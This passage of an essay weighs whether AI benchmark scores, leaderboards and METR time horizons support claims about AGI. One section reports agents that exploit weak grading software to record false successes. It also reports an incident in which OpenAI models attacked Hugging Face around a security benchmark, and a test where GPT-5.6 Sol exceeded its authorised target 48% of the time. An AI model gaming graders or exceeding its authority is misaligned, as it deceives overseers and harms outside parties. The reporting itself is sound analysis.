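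*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests. It found that a few companies were privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best one's rating. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that AGI is not a milestone, also worked on the paper.

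Each rating reflects a model's real strength plus noise from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

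LMArena replied that the identical copies' ratings were within each other's margins of error, about 20 points either way. It also criticized a simulation in which private testing raised ratings by 50 to 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as users vote on the released model. LMArena added that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

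LMArena is right about the simulation. With margins like those in the Cohere experiment, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 22 points too high, or three extra votes in a hundred. That could move a model up several places but not make a weak model look excellent. LMArena did agree to mark ratings as "provisional" until users cast 2,000 new votes when a company has tested more than ten versions at once.

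Meta's handling of Llama 4 was worse. An "experimental" version of its Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard, but Meta had not released that version. The Decoder (2025) reported that the released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, which voters seem to like. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

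Meta denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun said he had little to do with the project, but the gap between the experimental model's second place and the downloadable model's 32nd supports him. The second-place rating may have been accurate for the experimental model, but it was very weak evidence of how well the downloadable one performed.

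### The changing scores in Astra's launch post

OpenAI published its Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for *Fortune* and found changes to five measures. Some of the scores later changed again.

| Measure and model | First version | Revised version | Current page |
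|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| ExploitBench on recent flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
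| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI has since reversed the changes that most favored Astra. The remaining changes add 0.2 points for Astra and more for two of Anthropic's models. The revisions therefore left Astra with little advantage, but they show how easily such scores can change. The drop in Fable 5.1's mathematics score, for example, amounts to four problems.

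An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious and raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. They pointed out that this takes little time and helps with marketing.

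Reuel and Hardy also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation does not give the number of items in its hallucination test. With 100 items, the 95% interval around 4.2% would run from almost zero to about 8%, and a second result of 2% would not be surprising. With 10,000 items, the interval would be 3.8% to 4.6%, and a fall to 2% would mean that something about the test had changed.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said the score updates did not surprise him because the model version, settings, harness and grading usually keep changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

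Both accounts could be true. If honest staff recheck disappointing scores more carefully than pleasing ones, they will correct the errors that lower their model's score and miss many of the errors that raise it.

Another change supports Chen's account. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave 99.9%. Both are ARC Prize's results with the provider adapter, at different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI may have switched to the higher score to follow its footnote, which says scores are "the maximum at any effort". OpenAI discloses this policy, but the published score is still the best of several runs.

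### Who has seen the problems

OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath. It commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can see all of their statements and all but 50 of their solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed these terms after contributors and researchers raised concerns. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying for the work.

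Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on telling the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems about OpenAI's funding. In a discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, it said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Even without training on them, a company could benefit by testing each new version of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raised the score.

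Anthropic's results are the best evidence against this suspicion. Only OpenAI has privileged access, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the benchmark in June 2026, with 88% on the hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That access might explain some of Astra's four-problem lead over Fable 5.1, but a model can evidently solve about 36 of the 41 problems without it.

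### Wrong answers and weak graders

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The June version corrected 135 of the 350 problems and dropped 12. Scores then rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar, so the errors had mostly made models look worse than they were.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can expose contamination. A model that works out a problem will usually disagree with a wrong answer in the key, so a model that often gives the same wrong answers as the key has probably seen them during training.

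Grading can also be too strict about the form of an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, changed its scoring to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". After the change, the overall score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43, The Decoder reported.

Other graders are too lenient. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models had reached 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

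An agent can also learn to exploit weak grading software. Training often rewards a model for passing automatic checks, and an agent that cannot do a task may find another way to make the software record a success. Testers can guard against this by blocking the agent's access to the grading software, checking the real outcome and reading the log of the agent's actions.

Some models act far outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in an incident centred on ExploitGym, another security benchmark. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

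### Checks by outsiders

Held-out tasks are one remedy, but they work less well if they resemble the public tasks too closely. After Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis added more private test sets to its main index, according to TNW.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run all the benchmarks a company reports at a launch and publish the results the same day. The auditors would use both a standard setup and the company's own, and they would be able to survive the loss of any single funder. ARC Prize already did something close to this for Astra on one benchmark.

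Even without auditors, published scores would be easier to trust if developers disclosed their test settings. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored rival models in 18 evaluations, and the median difference from the published scores was about two points. In two coding tests, however, the difference was about 13 points because the rival models' developers had used different settings to produce or process the answers.

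Outsiders confirmed only some of OpenAI's claims about Astra. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives results from Epoch's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The table compares these results with OpenAI's claims and with the results from Artificial Analysis.

| OpenAI's claim about Astra | Independent result |
|---|---|
| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize got the same score, but only with the provider adapter |
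| New records in mathematics | Epoch AI: 170 on its mathematics index, a record |
| "The world's most intelligent" model | Epoch AI: first, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. Artificial Analysis: 61, five points behind Fable 5.1 |
| "The best model for software engineering to date" | Epoch AI: 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis: 67, behind Fable 5.1's 70 |

OpenAI's own table barely supports the claim about software engineering. Astra leads in only three of the six coding rows, and in one of those by just 0.3 points. To its credit, the company also printed the general index from Artificial Analysis, on which Astra trails Fable 5.1. Readers therefore had to go beyond the opening paragraph to the full table to learn roughly what the outsiders found.

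### How much of the progress is real

An error that raises benchmark scores exaggerates progress only if it grows from one model to the next. If every model gains five points from lucky runs, the trend stays the same. Contamination is more worrying because public tasks and their solutions spread across the web as a benchmark ages, so later models are more likely to have been trained on them. Wrong answer keys make progress look smaller because they hold down the scores of the best models.

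Most of the measured errors are modest compared with recent gains. Choosing the best run might add two to six points on a test of 100 tasks. The suspicious successes on SWE-bench Verified add up to about six points, and undisclosed settings changed scores by 10 to 13 points in the worst cases here. By comparison, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. Contamination may have contributed to that rise, but when OpenAI tested for it, it found much less on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

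The most reliable evidence comes from tests that avoid most of these faults. On ARC Prize's private games, the best score with the standard harness rose by about 80 points between March and November 2026. On the software flaws from that summer, Astra scored 39.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% even though it had looser limits. Faulty scoring could explain some of the gap between Astra and its closest rivals and some perfect scores on old public tests, but not most of the improvement since the start of 2026.

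## Whether high scores show general ability

Even if Astra's scores are accurate, they support a claim about AGI only if the tests measure general ability. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", mainly how efficiently a system adapts to something new, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general. Rebecca Johnson said that a high score can show that a system performs well on a benchmark, but cannot by itself show that the system has crossed into a different category of intelligence.

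Both are right about a single score, but OpenAI cites many scores. A system that does well at mathematics, programming, science and unfamiliar games looks much more general than one that only plays chess.

### What an exam takes for granted

A school can learn a lot about how well its pupils read from a vocabulary test, because people learn many of their words by reading. A dictionary app would get full marks on the same test, but it couldn't follow a children's story. The test works for pupils because people with large vocabularies usually have other abilities too, which isn't necessarily true of software.

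Psychologists call this issue construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what the test is meant to measure. A test can therefore be valid for one claim but not another, or for people but not machines.

One of their examples is the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This matters little for students, because one who can solve a problem with easy numbers could also solve it with awkward ones, given a calculator. But language models often struggled with larger numbers, so a good AIME score did not show that they could handle them. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because a student who understands it will usually get them all right, whereas a model may get one wording right and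 another wrong.

That example is dated, because an agent that can run code can handle large numbers. The problem remains for any exam that leaves out a skill because every competent person has it.

A test can also be narrower than its name suggests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, but 41% of them are in mathematics (University of Sydney, 2026). In its advice to people choosing AI tools, the university said the exam reveals almost nothing about which model to use for a job that is mostly writing or customer service.

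### What benchmark designers check

The argument that benchmarks cannot support claims about general ability dates back at least to 2021, when Raji, Bender and colleagues published *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They criticized AI researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general systems, and argued that those benchmarks lacked the construct validity for that role.

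Bean and colleagues later checked how widespread such problems were. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to discard irrelevant papers, which left 522. Then 29 experts sorted these by hand and reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

About 78% of these papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 27% of the benchmarks, the designers chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

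When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it is not direct evidence about ARC-AGI-3. It does show that researchers often published benchmarks without checking their validity.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability precisely, keep unrelated demands such as a strict answer format from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability. They should also explain any reuse of older material, test for contamination, compare models statistically, study the models' errors, and argue explicitly that the test measures the ability. Studying errors is especially useful because it can show what a test measures. For example, if most models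 fail the train benchmark because they misread the timetable, the benchmark mainly measures reading.

The reviewers applied their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They judged it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but wanted more clarity from anyone who uses it as a test of logical reasoning. Inferring AGI from a benchmark score is a much larger step than inferring logical reasoning.

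### Do "reasoning" tests measure reasoning?

Psychologists have a standard way to check what a test measures. Two tests of the same ability should rank people in a similar order, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this check to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

Scores on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with scores on knowledge benchmarks as with scores on other reasoning benchmarks. A single estimate of each model's ability predicted its answers on both kinds of test almost as well as separate estimates for reasoning and knowledge. The researchers could therefore learn little from the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" about how the tests differed.

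Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice tests, short-answer tests that software checks for an exact match, and free-answer tests that another AI model grades. In a set of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, but it seems to measure reasoning more. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

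Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) reached the same conclusion about BBQ by a different method. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, took results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Its software estimated each question's difficulty and how well the question separated strong models from weak ones, without information about what any benchmark was meant to test. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety.

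The software also correctly predicted 79% of the time whether a model would get an unseen question right, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on that benchmark. So the two abilities capture something real about the models, but their names are less certain. The benchmark that best matched "general reasoning" was MMLU-Pro, an exam in many academic subjects, so "general knowledge" might be just as good a name.

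Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could have led it to identify different abilities. Its analysis included six tests of reasoning and ten of safety, so it is not very surprising that it identified reasoning and safety as abilities. All the models in the analysis date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Scores that rise together

Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge tests rank models in nearly the same order. Someone who trusts benchmarks can welcome this finding, since tests of very different subjects might agree because they all measure one general ability. The researchers acknowledge that such an ability may account for much of the agreement.

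Psychologists have made this argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

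Epoch AI uses this agreement to build its capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is large when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and small when they range from easy to very hard.

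Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. If the train benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4o should score σ(4 × −0.23), or about 28%, and GPT-5 should score σ(4 × 0.65), or about 93%. With a slope of 1, they would score about 44% and 66%.

Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and used software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average, which is a good fit for a method that describes each model with one number.

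Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The index has no maximum and no mark for human level, and Epoch AI says that a score is meaningful only in comparison with those of other models. Astra's 166 shows that it was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 and well ahead of GPT-5, but it cannot show that Astra is AGI.

The average adult would be difficult to place on a single scale with AI models. Most adults can solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but could only guess at the science questions in GPQA Diamond, while the leading models of mid-2024 did much better on the science questions than on the puzzles. A single score for the average adult would misstate how adults compare with those models on one of the two tests.

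### What a common factor leaves open

Researchers measure the strength of a common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test takers. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies it to language models and compares the results with figures for people and with an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a figure for newer benchmarks.

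| Test takers | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| People | Typical sets of mental tests | 40–60% |
| 591 language models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 benchmarks | About 66% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| 8 models from March 2023 to March 2024 (Krakauer) | 4 benchmarks | 92% |
| 4 models from September 2024 onwards (Krakauer) | 4 benchmarks | 64% |
| Models with at least 8 scores (Epoch AI) | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half |

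Krakauer suggests that the factor weakened when companies began building models that specialise in reasoning, but his data are too limited to show this. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Other studies disagree about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found three, including separate factors for reasoning and comprehension, and another that found only one.

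Even a strong common factor would not prove that models have one general ability. Anyone who rated cars built between 1950 and 2026 on their brakes, heating and radios would find a strong common factor. The ratings would rise together because manufacturers improved all three over the same decades, not because good brakes improve the radio.

AI companies have also been improving many abilities at once. Krakauer points out that models, unlike people in a psychologist's sample, are not independent test takers, because companies build each one to beat the last, train them on overlapping data and know which benchmarks matter. Epoch AI adds that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations between test scores. Psychologists disagree even about whether *g* in people is a single ability that causes good scores or only a useful summary of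 many overlapping abilities.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and models become good at many things because customers want many skills and companies pay to develop them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

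The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. In a deep world, Astra's high scores are a good reason to expect it to handle an unfamiliar job, but in a contingent world they show that OpenAI has paid for many skills, which may not include those the job requires.

Epoch AI found some weak evidence for the contingent world. After removing the main factor in the scores, it found a smaller one linked to higher scores on agent tasks and lower scores on vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude", because Anthropic's models of 2024 and 2025 ranked highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. A year later the weakness had gone, and Claude Fable 5 led both parts of FrontierMath. The improvement fits either world, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly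 or improved some deeper ability.

A good test would be an unusual benchmark that developers had not trained for. ARC-AGI-3 came close in the spring of 2026. A version of GPT-5.5 set a record of about 162 on Epoch AI's index in April, but ARC Prize measured GPT-5.5 at 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's games. The harness partly explains the low score, but a record on the index clearly did not guarantee success at new tasks that many people could do.

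### A scorecard of ten human abilities

A common factor comes from differences between models, so it cannot reveal an ability that all of them lack. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by starting from human abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results.

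The researchers took ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10 points. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The scorecard describes many kinds of task, with examples, rather than using a fixed set of questions as most benchmarks do. Anyone can grade a system on these tasks with the best tests available.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
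| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a passage of text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remember the gist of a story | 0 | 0 |
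| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Notice what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech or keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this inability to store memories perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a model with such "amnesia" has to learn its user's situation again in every conversation.

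They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can take in a huge amount of text at once can reread its old conversations instead of remembering them. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. Brockman would call the choice of method a detail. The scorecard's tasks partly support him, because a system with good notes could retell a story a week later without any change to its weights. Astra's memory score could therefore depend on whether the evaluator allows notes.

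In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published in AI Frontiers, the scorecard's team named visual processing and continual learning as the hardest problems left. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. The 57% score is therefore a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, and critics who quote it against Brockman are using a score from two generations of models ago.

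### Why the weights matter

The total depends heavily on weighting the abilities equally. If the evaluators gave 20 points each to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and divided the other 40 equally among the remaining seven abilities, GPT-5 would score 74. If they gave 40 points to long-term memory storage and divided the rest equally among the other nine, it would score 38.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still earn nine points for its speed. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely anticipated this objection. They say that other weights could be reasonable, that a system with a total of 90 and no memory would still be severely limited, and that people should report all ten scores instead of just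 the total.

Others dispute what the scorecard leaves out. It excludes six physical or sensory abilities that McGrew had included, such as touch and smell, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival score that gives half its weight to sensing and movement, so a system with perfect mental abilities but no body would get 50%. Neither choice is a mistake, since the two scores measure different things, but only the first fits a definition of AGI as mental work.

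*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more serious problem for the argument about AGI. The scorecard covers many areas, so a system cannot pass by doing well in only a few, but passing does not require it to transfer its abilities to unfamiliar conditions. A company in Epoch AI's contingent world could train a system on each of the ten abilities separately and reach 100. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by telling evaluators to rephrase questions and use similar but new ones. This would catch memorised answers, but not necessarily a system trained on every kind of task in the scorecard.

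The method of averaging is also open to dispute. An ordinary average gives 70% both to a system that scores 70% in every ability and to one with full marks in seven of ten abilities and zero in the rest. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for how balanced a system's abilities are. One simple way to penalise gaps is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The first system would still get 70%, but the second would get zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also get zero because of their memory scores, so the measure would show no progress between them. Such a strict measure can show whether a system lacks an ability entirely, but not how fast its other gaps are closing.

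### Weak points have dates

Astra's abilities are still uneven, or "jagged", the word Brockman used for its predecessors. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems most mathematicians would fail to solve, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests practical computer work.

It is harder to name simple tasks that the best models still fail. Walsh expects an eight-year-old to beat Astra at some simple tasks but didn't name any. Famous examples go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, ARC-AGI-3 looked like proof that models could not learn a simple game, but Astra's results had disproved that by September.

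A more recent candidate is learning from repeated practice. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a system improves with experience, as people usually do. AI systems struggled with it. This result matches the zero for memory storage on the scorecard, although the two tests are very different. But Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 all came out after July, so the result may no longer hold for the best models.

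Companies close gaps quickly partly because published weaknesses show them what to fix. If they fix each gap with special training, new ones could keep turning up elsewhere for years. But if each fix also helps with tasks nobody aimed at, gaps should become harder to find. Researchers could track this by counting how many easy new tasks they have to try before finding one that the latest model fails. If that number rises from one model to the next, the models are probably becoming more general, even if critics can always find a failure eventually.

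### Every gap, or a high average?

Under Google DeepMind's current definition, a system with any basic gap in its abilities is not AGI, while Morris and colleagues require only that it can do most cognitive tasks. Yet according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update to their paper placed AI systems at the "Emerging" level, not "Competent".

Requiring an AI to close every gap is too strict if the standard is meant to be based on people. A deaf novelist would lose most of the scorecard's ten points for auditory processing, but few people would doubt her general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, which is more than a college degree implies, so many well-educated adults would fall short of it.

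A high average score is too weak a test of general ability, because one serious weakness can make a system fail a whole job. Suppose a job requires all ten abilities, and a failure in any one ruins it. If failures are independent, a system with 92% reliability in each ability would complete the job about 43% of the time. A system with perfect reliability in nine abilities and 20% in the tenth has the same average but would complete the job only 20% of the time. A system that cannot retain anything new will struggle in almost any job that lasts more than a day, whereas poor hearing matters only in some jobs.

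A better standard would therefore allow gaps that affect only a few kinds of work, but not gaps that affect most work. Brockman's April standard comes close, since it requires a model to be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer, even where it is weakest. So the 99.9% he cited in September is weak evidence that Astra meets this standard, and the more relevant AutomationBench score suggests that it does not.

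## Whether rising scores can date AGI

A model that fails most tests of practical computer work today may soon pass them. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, and a forecast like his depends more on the fourth premise, that scores will keep rising, than on any single score. Predicting a date also requires knowing how fast scores will rise and which score would amount to AGI. Most benchmarks have no such score. A model could solve every mathematics problem in FrontierMath and still be unable to run an office.

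### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, a scale that has meaning outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The model then tries each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

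Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the same S-shaped function σ as Epoch AI's capability index:

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part inside σ is zero and the success rate is 50%, so METR defines the horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and finds an 80% horizon the same way. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the same paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes β about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then succeed at about 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

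A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

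In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They wrote that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years.

METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and estimated the trend again. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The time horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold or 17-fold a year, depending on the starting year. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, as the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the trend since 2023.

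The newest horizons are very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729, and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," according to Understanding AI. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

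Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more as fewer tasks remain that are too hard for the models. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, its time-horizon estimates for recent AI models fell by up to 20%, while those for older ones changed less.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time and has not been tested.

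*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which add much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse where judgement is needed. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

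### Nine dates from one trend

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A month-long software task takes about 167 hours of work, which is about 31 times as long, or five doublings. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, AI would be able to do month-long tasks 980 days after that release, in July 2028. If it doubles every 89 days, AI would be able to do them in February 2027.

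A 50% success rate is low for a month's work. Reaching 80% takes 2.3 more doublings than reaching 50%, because 80% horizons are about five times shorter. METR's curve implies that the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, so reaching 99% takes 7.7 more doublings than reaching 50%.

| Required success rate | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
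| 50% | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
| 80% | October 2029 | July 2028 | September 2027 |
| 99% | September 2032 | June 2030 | December 2028 |

The nine dates span more than five and a half years, although they all start from the same model and use METR's own growth rates. The range would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the first measurement.

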